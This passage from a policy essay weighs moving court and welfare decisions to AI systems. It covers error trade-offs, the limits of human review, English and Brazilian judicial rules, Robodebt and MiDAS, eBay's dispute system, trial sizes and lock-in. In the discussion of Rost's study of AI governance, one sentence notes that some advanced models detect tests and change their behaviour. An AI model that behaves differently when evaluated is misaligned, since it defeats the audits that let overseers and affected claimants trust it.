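| Lenient | 500 | 100 | 94% |
| Strict | 100 | 400 | 95% |

The office could choose the strict setting and say that it simply picked the more accurate one. The strict setting prevents 400 more wrong payments than the lenient one but causes 300 more wrong refusals. It is better only if a wrong refusal is less than 1.33 times (400/300) as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would say the ratio is far higher, because a wrong refusal leaves a disabled person without income. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which is a choice of values that a minister should have to defend in public.

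Officials presented value judgments as neutral findings long before AI. Caputo notes that critics have said the apparent neutrality of scientific advisers can hide a political choice. McMahon's ruling makes it harder for American officials to blame the software. But it came more than a year after the grants were cancelled, and her order did not require the government to pay the money immediately.

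### The case that AI makes agencies easier to scrutinise

The grants case also supports the other side. DOGE's questions and ChatGPT's answers were in writing and showed that the chatbot had flagged one grant because a book explored "a Black-led project". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) calls such direct proof of discrimination extremely rare in constitutional cases. If two officials had sorted the grants in conversation, the judge might never have learned their reasons. However, officials who have read the ruling may word their prompts more carefully in future.

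Caputo's general argument rests on the hope that AI can make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand what it decided, why, and who was responsible. Agencies have become hard to follow partly because of procedures meant to hold them to account. A recent American air-quality rule that changed one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. With AI, a legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how changing them would alter it. A claimant who now gets a form letter could instead get an explanation of what her medical evidence failed to show.

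Most of these benefits can be achieved by using AI to assist officials, so they give little support to replacing officials. For example, an AI system can explain a human official's decision to a claimant as easily as its own. Caputo's best argument for a transfer is that one central system is easier to correct than several thousand caseworkers. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, also thinks AI could reduce inconsistent decisions by junior officials, but warns that its opacity threatens core values of administrative law.

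How serious that opacity is depends on its cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements for governing AI. One involves COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess them if a court ordered disclosure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Disclosure is less useful for the most advanced models. Some of them can detect tests and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not reveal how it will treat real claimants. Rost alone rated the arrangements, and he offers this pattern as a hypothesis.

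Caputo accepts that his proposal could fail. It works only if the effort needed to check AI systems grows more slowly than the complexity of what they do. If each more capable system needs proportionately more auditing, the audits will become one more layer of procedure that few people outside the agency can follow.

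## Whether human review answers the objections

Most of the objections so far seem weaker if an AI system only proposes a decision and a human has to approve it. The judge who signs the draft has the legal authority to decide. The buyer of the washing machine knows who is responsible for the result. A judge who reads the draft can also correct its mistakes.

The judge must do different amounts of work to provide each of these benefits. Her signature may give the judgment its legal form even if she never read the draft. She can also take the blame for a draft she didn't read, though she couldn't explain it to the buyer. But she can correct a mistake only if she notices it.

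Suppose the draft refuses the refund and leaves out the second repairer's letter. A judge who reads only the draft will find nothing wrong with it, so she needs the file and the time to read it. She also needs enough experience of guarantee claims to doubt a retailer's technician, and the freedom to disagree with the draft. If the ministry makes her give written reasons for every draft she rejects but not for those she approves, approving is always easier.

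Human reviewers may rarely change a computer's decision if they lack the time or freedom to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, and the group determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch. Their reasons included lack of time and fear of their supervisors.

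Vos expects the same of judges. In an August 2026 lecture reported in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he said that if a judge receives 1,000 machine decisions, time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval". Reading 1,000 files takes about 19 working weeks at 40 minutes each, and less than two at four minutes each.

### The English and Brazilian rules

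The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set out its rules on 9 October 2026 in the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued the statement shortly before he was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls. Under the rules, AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning" (quoted in Legal Cheek). The ban also covers assessing evidence (Scottish Legal News, *England*). Judges must review, verify and approve every output they use, and they remain fully accountable (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

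The statement therefore seems to rule out the usual compromise, in which an AI system writes the judgment and a judge only approves it, because the system would have supplied the reasoning. The judiciary's pilots covered more modest tasks, such as summaries, chronologies and document analysis. A tax tribunal judge had already used AI carefully for one of these tasks in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, he disclosed that he had used it to summarise documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate.

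Checking an AI system's work thoroughly uses up much of the time the system saves. If a judge can verify a summary of 300 pages only by reading all 300, she gains little from the summary. The pilots also tested how much human checking the tools need, which will largely determine whether the tools save any time.

Brazil's National Council of Justice gives judges more freedom to use language models in Resolution 615 of March 2025. Judges may use them to support decisions and help with drafting, but a model may not decide a case on its own. The judge must verify and revise the model's output and remains fully responsible. The resolution also prohibits systems whose results a human cannot review or change. Judges may choose whether to mention in a judgment that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record that use.

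That record would let an auditor compare judges who use AI drafts with those who don't. The losing party may never learn there was a draft. Time is also a problem in Brazil, where judges make about nine decisions per working day, or one every 53 minutes in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts raised the number of decisions to 27 a day, a judge would have less than 18 minutes to read each file and check the draft against it.

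Under Council of Europe guidelines, the output of generative AI is never binding and people always have effective access to a human judge. An AI-generated draft therefore has no legal force of its own, but a judge may still approve every draft despite being free to reject them.

### What happens when people check machines

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to defend flawed systems. He proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system. The agency would then have to justify the human review as well as the AI system.

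Reviewers can accept too much of a system's advice or reject the wrong parts of it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied both errors in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a paper on felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there received a score estimating each defendant's risk of reoffending. The scores led them to give longer sentences to high-risk defendants and shorter ones to low-risk defendants. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

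This is partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. These overrides look like mistakes if reoffending is the only measure, but many people would defend them because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. A court therefore has to decide what its judges are trying to achieve before it can count good and bad overrides.

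In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations on bail. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better. This suggests that a court should care who its reviewers are, because the "human in the loop" could be either kind of judge.

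These studies used statistical scores. A language model also writes an argument for its answer, which may be harder to resist. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by over 20 points. The experiment is small and doctors aren't judges, but it measures how often a trained person notices a mistake in a fluent answer, which a court needs to know.

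Human review sometimes improves decisions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A court that introduces an AI system because the system is more accurate than its judges therefore has the least reason to expect those judges to improve the system's decisions.

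### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system gets 8 per cent of claims wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of its errors but also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct results. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct results that she overturns, the final error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The error rate after review is 0.08 × 0.7 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.0744, or 7.44 per cent. For 100,000 claims, the reviewer corrects 2,400 errors and introduces 1,840, so there are 560 fewer errors. She overturns 4.24 per cent of the drafts, but 43 per cent of those changes are for the worse, so the overturn rate alone doesn't show that she checks carefully.

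The table varies the catch rate. It assumes that each error costs £2,000, as in the earlier example, and that a review costs £20, a tenth of the £200 that a full human decision costs.

| Errors caught | Final error rate | Change in errors per 100,000 claims | Benefit after £2m for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.04% | +1,040 | −£4.08m |
| 23% | 8.00% | 0 | −£2.00m |
| 30% | 7.44% | −560 | −£0.88m |
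| 50% | 5.84% | −2,160 | +£2.32m |
| 80% | 3.44% | −4,560 | +£7.12m |

Below 23 per cent, review makes decisions less accurate. It covers its cost only above about 36 per cent. At about 61 per cent, the AI system and the reviewer together match the 5 per cent error rate assumed earlier for human judges working alone.

A court can't simply choose the bottom row, because catching more errors takes more time. If the reviewer needs 20 minutes instead of four to catch 80 per cent of errors, the reviews cost £10 million and the court is £0.88 million worse off, the same loss as with the hurried reviewer who catches 30 per cent. Parties who value accuracy more would decide differently. If an error costs £10,000, as it easily might in a benefits case, the slower review is well worth the money.

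Review also becomes harder to justify as the AI system improves. If the system gets only 2 per cent of claims wrong and the reviewer still overturns 2 per cent of correct results (*f*), she has to catch 98 per cent of the errors to avoid adding more than she removes. She may intervene less often when the system is usually right, so *f* could fall too. If it fell to 0.5 per cent, she would need to catch about 25 per cent of the errors, but she may also stop looking for errors if she rarely finds one.

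It may be better to review fewer cases properly. Suppose the court can identify 10,000 doubtful claims that contain half of the system's 8,000 errors, for example by checking whether the result changes when the arguments are reordered. Having judges review each of these claims at the full £200 costs the same £2 million. If they catch 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct results, the final error rate is 5.32 per cent. The system alone decides the other 90,000 claims, and the 4,000 errors among them will stand unless somebody appeals. The court would have to defend the scheme on that basis, and couldn't claim that a human had approved every decision.

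### Lord Sales and the loss of skill

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, accepts some automated decisions but doubts that human checking will last. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026) reports his speech at a conference on AI and the legal profession in November 2026. He suggested that AI might make the first decision in regulatory, planning or welfare cases, with a human court able to review it. He also thought AI might be tried in low-value civil disputes, especially if the parties agree, but called serious criminal cases "plainly a very different matter".

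An appeal has an advantage over routine approval because the losing party tells the judge where to look for the mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who wrongly lose file an appeal, and the judge corrects 90 per cent of those cases. Suppose also that 5 per cent of those who rightly lose file an appeal, and the judge wrongly reverses 5 per cent of those results. The judge then hears 7,000 appeals for £1.4 million, and the final error rate is 6.07 per cent. That is cheaper and more accurate than the £2 million review that catches 30 per cent of errors. But if only 10 per cent of the people who wrongly lose file an appeal, the error rate rises to 7.51 per cent. The remaining errors will also fall mostly on people who don't know how to appeal or can't spare the time.

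Sales warned that the human reviewer could gradually become a rubber stamp. The more reliable the AI system becomes, the more readily people will accept its answers, and he thinks they may also lose the skill to judge them. Lawyers learn which cases matter by reading 50 of them, and learn to write by having someone more experienced criticise their drafts. If AI does this work, a firm may become more productive this year but have nobody fit to supervise the AI in ten years. He thinks judges' critical faculties would also waste away if they stopped researching and writing. In Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he says that losing the ability to recognise a wrong answer is a greater long-term danger than the wrong answer itself.

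Some evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the change, doctors working without AI found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After they had become used to AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods and assigned nobody at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But these doctors were experienced and the drop came within months, so junior lawyers who never learned to work without AI could be affected more.

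Sales's remedy is to train some lawyers without AI. He expects the profession to need fewer people but to invest more in a small group of experts who can challenge AI's work. A reader of Legal Cheek replied that juniors will spend their careers working with AI and should learn to judge its output from the start. Both could be right, because a trainee could write her own answer first and then compare it with the AI's.

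A court that hears 100,000 small claims a year at 40 minutes each needs about 42 full-time judges. If AI decides the claims and judges hear only 5,000 appeals, the court needs about two. Those two can't have learned by deciding ordinary small claims, because no human decides them any more. To preserve that skill, the court would have to pay judges to decide some claims that the AI system could have decided for almost nothing, and this spending is among the easiest for a ministry to cut.

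### Who answers for a decision that nobody made

An American lawsuit, *Phillips v. Parlade*, concerned a state judge who had allegedly left a ruling entirely to AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, the plaintiff argued that such a ruling was not the act of a judge, so judicial immunity, which protects judges from being sued for their decisions, did not apply. Gloria Navarro, a federal judge in Nevada, rejected the argument in a ruling reported in August 2026, without deciding whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law allowed it.

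To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether judges normally do that kind of thing, where it happened, whether it arose from a case the judge was handling and whether she was acting as a judge. None of these questions is about how she reached the decision, and for good reason. If an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, any losing party could make one and sue the judge.

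Despite judges' immunity from lawsuits, the losing party can still appeal and a disciplinary body can still act. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, partly because he had tossed a coin to settle a dispute over when a parent could see a child. But his conduct was discovered because he tossed the coin in court. If a judge approves a draft without reading it, the judgment looks like any other, so the lapse is hard to detect unless the court records how long she had the file open.

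Human approval can therefore leave the buyer with fewer people to hold responsible. She can't sue the judge, and the supplier can say it provided only a draft. If the ministry had openly let the AI system decide, it would have had to answer for the system's error rate. Because a judge signs every decision, the ministry can instead treat each error as that judge's mistake.

The signature can also be unfair to the judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A judge with four minutes per draft is in this position. The Birss statement makes her fully accountable, which is fair only if the court gives her enough time to check.

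### Assistance that turns into transfer

A court could reach this point without anyone proposing a transfer. It might begin with AI summaries, then add a list of issues, a suggested result and finally a draft judgment. The court can describe each small addition as assistance. Judges in the JudgeGPT trial were already asking for outcomes and reasoning from a tool meant to help them find the law. Nobody in such a court has to show that AI decides as well as judges do, because officially the judges still decide.

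The English rules offer some protection by requiring a steering group to oversee every new AI tool, so a supplier can't add a drafting function unnoticed. The group is less likely to notice judges relying more heavily on a tool it has already approved. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, distinguishes assistance from influence. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she worries AI will produce "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". A reviewer may not catch this, because the formulation may contain no error.

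The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, makes a similar distinction for witnesses. It recommends that they declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*. Checking the final text of a statement or judgment for obvious errors would not show whether AI had influenced it. For example, a summary could be accurate in every sentence but give the retailer's technician three paragraphs and the second repairer one line, and that imbalance may lead the judge to believe the technician.

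It matters whether a judge reaches a decision before or after using AI. Rozenberg reports in *Judging AI* that Birss told an audience he gives a judgment to an AI tool only after he has finished writing it, and asks the tool to find inconsistencies. The reasoning is then his own, and he can reject any suggestion. When he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023, he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. Both practices keep the decision with the judge, but neither saves the time he spends reaching it, so they would do little to shorten a queue of cases.

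A court can measure whether drafts have moved the power to decide away from its judges. It could take closed files on which judges might reasonably disagree, and give half of a group of judges a draft favouring the buyer and the other half a draft favouring the retailer. If 80 per cent of the first half find for the buyer but only 35 per cent of the second half do, the draft changes the result in at least 45 per cent of decisions. With a difference of 5 points, the judges would still be deciding almost everything themselves. With a difference of 45, the court has already transferred a large part of its decisions, and whoever wants to keep the drafts should have to justify that transfer.

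## Testing a transfer and being able to undo it

A government can learn most of what it needs to know about an automated system before anyone's income depends on it. Australia and Michigan automated the recovery of benefit payments without learning enough first, and the people they accused had to find the faults.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits depended on what a recipient earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid her over a longer period, but not how much she had earned in each fortnight. From July 2015 the welfare agency used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, that spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income she had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system raised a debt. In approving a settlement with recipients, Murphy (2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*) said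 officials should have seen that many of them don't earn a steady income.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

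The student then had to disprove the debt. This often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which the department could have demanded itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* also describes the onus of proof as moving from the agency to the recipient. The government had never shown that averaging worked, so each recipient had to prove it wrong in her own case, and she could not do so if she had lost her payslips.

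The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. At the peak in 2017 it sent 20,000 debt notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party that draws on the later Royal Commission.

The government continued the Robodebt scheme until November 2019, although APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. The courts approved one settlement in 2021 and another, worth A$475 million, on 23 June 2026. People who want an individual assessment under the second settlement will have to wait until mid-2028 for the first payments (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), 13 years after the scheme began.

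The Greens' page gives Robodebt's suggested savings as A$1.5 billion and the Royal Commission's estimate of its net cost as A$565 million. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions, though the two cost figures may not count the same things. Compensation can't repair all the harm. Two mothers who took part in the litigation had sons who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

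The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that a pilot began in April 2015, about three months before the date Murphy gives for the start of the scheme. That left little time for people to dispute their debts and for the agency to learn from the results.

### MiDAS

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It cost $47 million, according to a Guardian report relayed by Boing Boing (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

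If the records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, that the system spread people's earnings evenly over time, gave them ten days to answer and treated a missing answer as fraud. Fraud requires intent, so if the allegations are right, MiDAS inferred intent from a failure to reply.

People could appeal, but many didn't know they needed to. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Of the appeals that people did bring, only 8 per cent upheld the claim of fraud.

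MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found 93 per cent to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reported that about 20,000 people were falsely accused in cases that MiDAS decided with no human involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 further cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that by May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had examined that year. Staff involvement may have reduced the error rate, although the two groups of cases may also have differed, and an error rate of almost half is still very bad.

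The agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would check the findings, and the state agreed to wider reforms in 2017. Replacing the software took much longer. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system, which would take two years to introduce. In the meantime, MiDAS, which had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, had to handle claims during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed the system to decide some kinds of suspected fraud under the emergency relief law, such as the use of false documents to qualify.

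### Would better AI have prevented this?

Defenders of AI can reply that both systems applied crude rules that no modern system would need. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares Robodebt to giving a task to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. This is a fair point about accuracy, since a current language model given the student's payslips would very probably notice that she earned nothing while on benefits. But we can't learn from either case how well such a model would judge a disputed claim.

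The Robodebt system never had the payslips, and no model, however capable, can work out from an annual total when somebody earned the money. If an agency also tells the model to treat silence as an admission, a model that is better at following instructions will apply that rule more reliably. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that even simple systems can encode their makers' prejudices, in this case the idea that people on benefits are potential cheats. Once a government has included A$1.5 billion of savings in its plans, officials have a reason not to look for errors, because each one they find reduces the savings.

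The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which would apply to any technology. It recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind projected savings, listen to frontline staff while designing a scheme, and tell senior officials when a tribunal decision raises a serious legal problem. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The commission found that Robodebt was "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. That finding applies less to a language model because a ministry can change the model's instructions in minutes, although somebody still has to notice that they need changing.

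### What eBay's 60 million disputes show

Supporters of automation prefer to cite eBay, the online marketplace. Local Government Lawyer reported that Vos used eBay's 60 million disputes a year as evidence that many people want a fast, machine-enabled result when the sum is small. About 90 per cent of the disputes are handled without human involvement, according to PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*.

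The service began in 1999 as an experiment that received about 200 disputes in two weeks. Its founder, Ethan Katsh, says in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR* that those 200 probably took more human effort than the 60 million do now. Colin Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, describes the system he built for eBay from 2003. The software asks what went wrong and helps the buyer and seller negotiate. eBay or its payment company decides only if the buyer and seller can't agree, so there are fewer decisions than the 60 million disputes.

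The system seems to have been good for business. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, compared what buyers spent in the three months before and after a given month. Buyers who had no dispute that month spent 8 per cent more afterwards, and those who filed one spent about 14 per cent more. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than buyers who had none. The only group that spent less had waited over six weeks for a result, and Rule concludes that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait. This is useful evidence that delay matters to people, although the buyers who filed disputes may have been keener shoppers to begin with. Rule's measure doesn't distinguish buyers who wrongly lost from those who rightly lost, so it can't show whether the decisions were correct.

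A public court would also find much of the design hard to copy. eBay's average dispute is over $100. It deliberately avoided a system of precedents, and it gave buyers no open text box for their first complaint, in case they used it to insult the seller. In the washing-machine case, the buyer would have had to find a menu option that covered sheets from a holiday flat. eBay also automatically granted every buyer's first appeal against a penalty for not paying. eBay loses little by this, but a court that did the same would take €480 from the retailer each time. Rule also admits that users rarely saw eBay as impartial.

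eBay used people for some harder disputes, such as complaints from car sellers that buyers were threatening them with bad reviews. A bad review could cost a seller more than $1,000 in lost sales. eBay sent these cases in rotation to three outside organisations, whose evaluators applied published guidelines for a fee of $130. Its experience therefore supports automating low-value, repetitive disputes, especially where the parties can settle, but not everything a small-claims court does. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* describes how American state and local courts have begun to use similar tools. Those courts may provide better evidence.

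### Testing the system on guarantee claims

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to decide 20,000 guarantee claims a year. It could begin by running the system on every claim while judges decide them as before, without showing the system's answers to anyone in the case. The ministry could then compare the system's decisions with the judges', and no buyer would lose money because of the system's mistakes.

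A silent run has two weaknesses. First, the system may benefit from the judge's work. If the judge asks at the hearing what else the buyer washes in her machine, the answer goes into the record that the system reads. After a transfer, there might be nobody to ask that question. Second, a silent run doesn't reveal how people would exploit the system, because they don't adapt to a system that has no effect on them. After being paid, some eBay sellers falsely reported that the sale had fallen through to recover their listing fee, and eBay had to start asking buyers for confirmation.

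The next stage is therefore a live trial. The ministry invites both sides in small claims to take part and, after both consent, randomly assigns their case to a judge or to the AI system. The assignment has to be random because, if people could choose, those with simple claims might prefer the system and make it look more accurate than it is. Everyone keeps the right to a full appeal to a judge. Independent judges also check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, since people who never received proper notice, as in Michigan, won't appear in the appeal statistics. The results apply only to people who agree to take part and to claims of that size, so evictions would need another trial.

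### How many claims a trial needs

Suppose judges get 10 per cent of claims wrong and the system gets 8 per cent wrong. A trial has to be large enough to distinguish this difference from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, the number of claims needed in each group is about

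*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the two conventions, a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and power of 80 per cent. With rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 claims in each group.

| Error rates | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
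| 10% and 9% | about 13,500 |

If both sides consent in one in five cases, the ministry gets 4,000 suitable claims a year, so a trial of 6,400 claims takes about 19 months. The supplier may have replaced the model by then.

A smaller trial can be misleading. If the system is four percentage points worse than the judges, a trial with 300 claims in each group will usually still show "no significant difference", and a supplier could present that result as proof that they are equal. If the ministry wants the system only because it is faster, it should decide beforehand how much worse it would accept. When both error rates are really 10 per cent, the trial needs about 3,500 claims in each group to rule out that the system is more than two points worse.

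Everyone also has to agree on what counts as an error. A panel of experienced judges could decide each claim again without knowing who decided it first, but panels make mistakes too. If the panel wrongly classifies 5 per cent of results in both groups, the apparent error rates become 14 and 12.2 per cent. Because this difference is smaller, the trial needs about 5,500 claims in each group. If each judge's decision costs £200, having three judges review even the original 6,400 claims would cost £3.84 million.

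A silent run needs far fewer claims because both the judge and the system decide every one. If a claim can only succeed or fail and they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim doesn't help to show which is more accurate. Suppose both are wrong in 6 per cent of claims, only the judge in 4 per cent and only the system in 2 per cent. The ministry then needs about 1,200 claims, and the panel has to examine only the 70 or so on which the two disagree. The panel should also check some of the others, because mistakes that both make would otherwise go unnoticed.

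A trial of this size would reveal little about unusual claims. If 2 per cent of buyers also use their machines for a holiday flat, a group of 3,200 contains only 64 of them. Detecting a fall in errors from 10 to 8 per cent on these buyers' claims alone would take about 160,000 claims of all kinds in each group. The ministry would do better to collect old claims of this kind and test the system on them separately.

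### An end date, and someone to go back to

The law that permits the trial should set an end date, after which judges decide the claims again unless the legislature renews the arrangement. Otherwise Whately's presumption gradually comes to favour the AI system. The English court rule that remained a "pilot" for almost ten years shows the risk of leaving the end date open. A two-year limit on Robodebt would have forced a decision in July 2017, after public criticism had begun and 28 months before the scheme ended. The government might have renewed it anyway, but it would have had to defend averaging in public.

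An end date is useful only if the court can go back to deciding cases without the system. Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that rules become harder to change once they are part of a technical system. Old habits and lobbying make code hard to change, much as they do written law, and outsiders have more trouble seeing the choices built into it. Judges may come to accept the system's limits as natural, lose the skill to question it, or leave because the job has become less attractive.

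Early choices can matter a great deal. Crootof cites an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs meant to follow the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those meant to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5. If a city adopts one of the strict programs, its budget may soon depend on the fines.

Crootof wrote about American courts where humans and AI share the work, and she says her concerns apply at least as much when no human takes part. She recommends compulsory updates and planned replacement, with a budget for both. A language model's instructions are easy to change, but the arrangements around it may be hard to change. Legislators may rewrite rules so that the system can apply them, and retailers may word their guarantees to suit it. The supplier also gains bargaining power. If returning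 to judges would cost the court £10 million, the supplier can charge almost that much extra before leaving becomes cheaper.

The invented court with 100,000 claims a year needed about 42 judges before the transfer and two afterwards. Suppose it then discovers the system is unreliable, switches it off and takes two years to rebuild its staff at a steady rate. During that time it receives 200,000 claims and decides about 105,000, leaving a backlog of about 95,000. The wait is then about 49 weeks, almost exactly the delay the transfer was supposed to end. The court could leave the system running while it hires, but then it would knowingly continue to issue unreliable decisions.

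To avoid this choice, the court could permanently assign a random 10 per cent of claims to judges. At £200 each, those 10,000 decisions would cost £2 million a year. About four judges would stay in practice and could train others, and the court could use their decisions to check whether the system was getting worse after each update. The court would still need its own copies of the instructions and test cases, and a contract that let it keep using a model after the supplier withdrew it.

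Lock-in raises the threshold in the formula *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*) by making the loss, *L*, larger. Suppose a good system brings a total gain, *G*, of 10, and a bad one does 5 units of harm a year. *L* is then 5 times the number of years the bad system stays in place, plus the loss from switching back.

| Situation | Years of harm | Cost of going back | *L* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
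| Judges are still in their posts | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Most judges have left | 4 | 5 | 25 | 0.71 |
| Laws and contracts have also adapted | 8 | 10 | 50 | 0.83 |

Lock-in doesn't increase *G* in the same way, because a court that could remove a good system would keep it anyway. A trial lowers the threshold because the court can stop early. Making the trial smaller doesn't lower it by itself, since that reduces *L* and *G* by the same proportion. At a probability of 0.5, the ministry could therefore justify a trial with the judges still in their posts, but not a transfer after which most of them would leave.

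### How much proof each decision needs

American law has a test for how careful a government must be before it takes something away from a person. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a wrong decision together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because he could recover the missed payments if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

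The test concerns procedures in individual cases, but the same three factors can help set the standard of proof for a transfer. Robodebt would have done badly on them because many of the people it affected were poor, income averaging carried an obvious risk of error, and the department could have asked employers for the missing records.

| Decision | Harm from an error | Most useful safeguard | Proof needed before a transfer |
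|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee claim for €480 | Usually repayable | Appeal to a judge | Silent run, then a random trial with consenting parties |
| Recovery of old benefit payments | Lost income and distress | Agency must prove each debt | The same, with no collection during a dispute |
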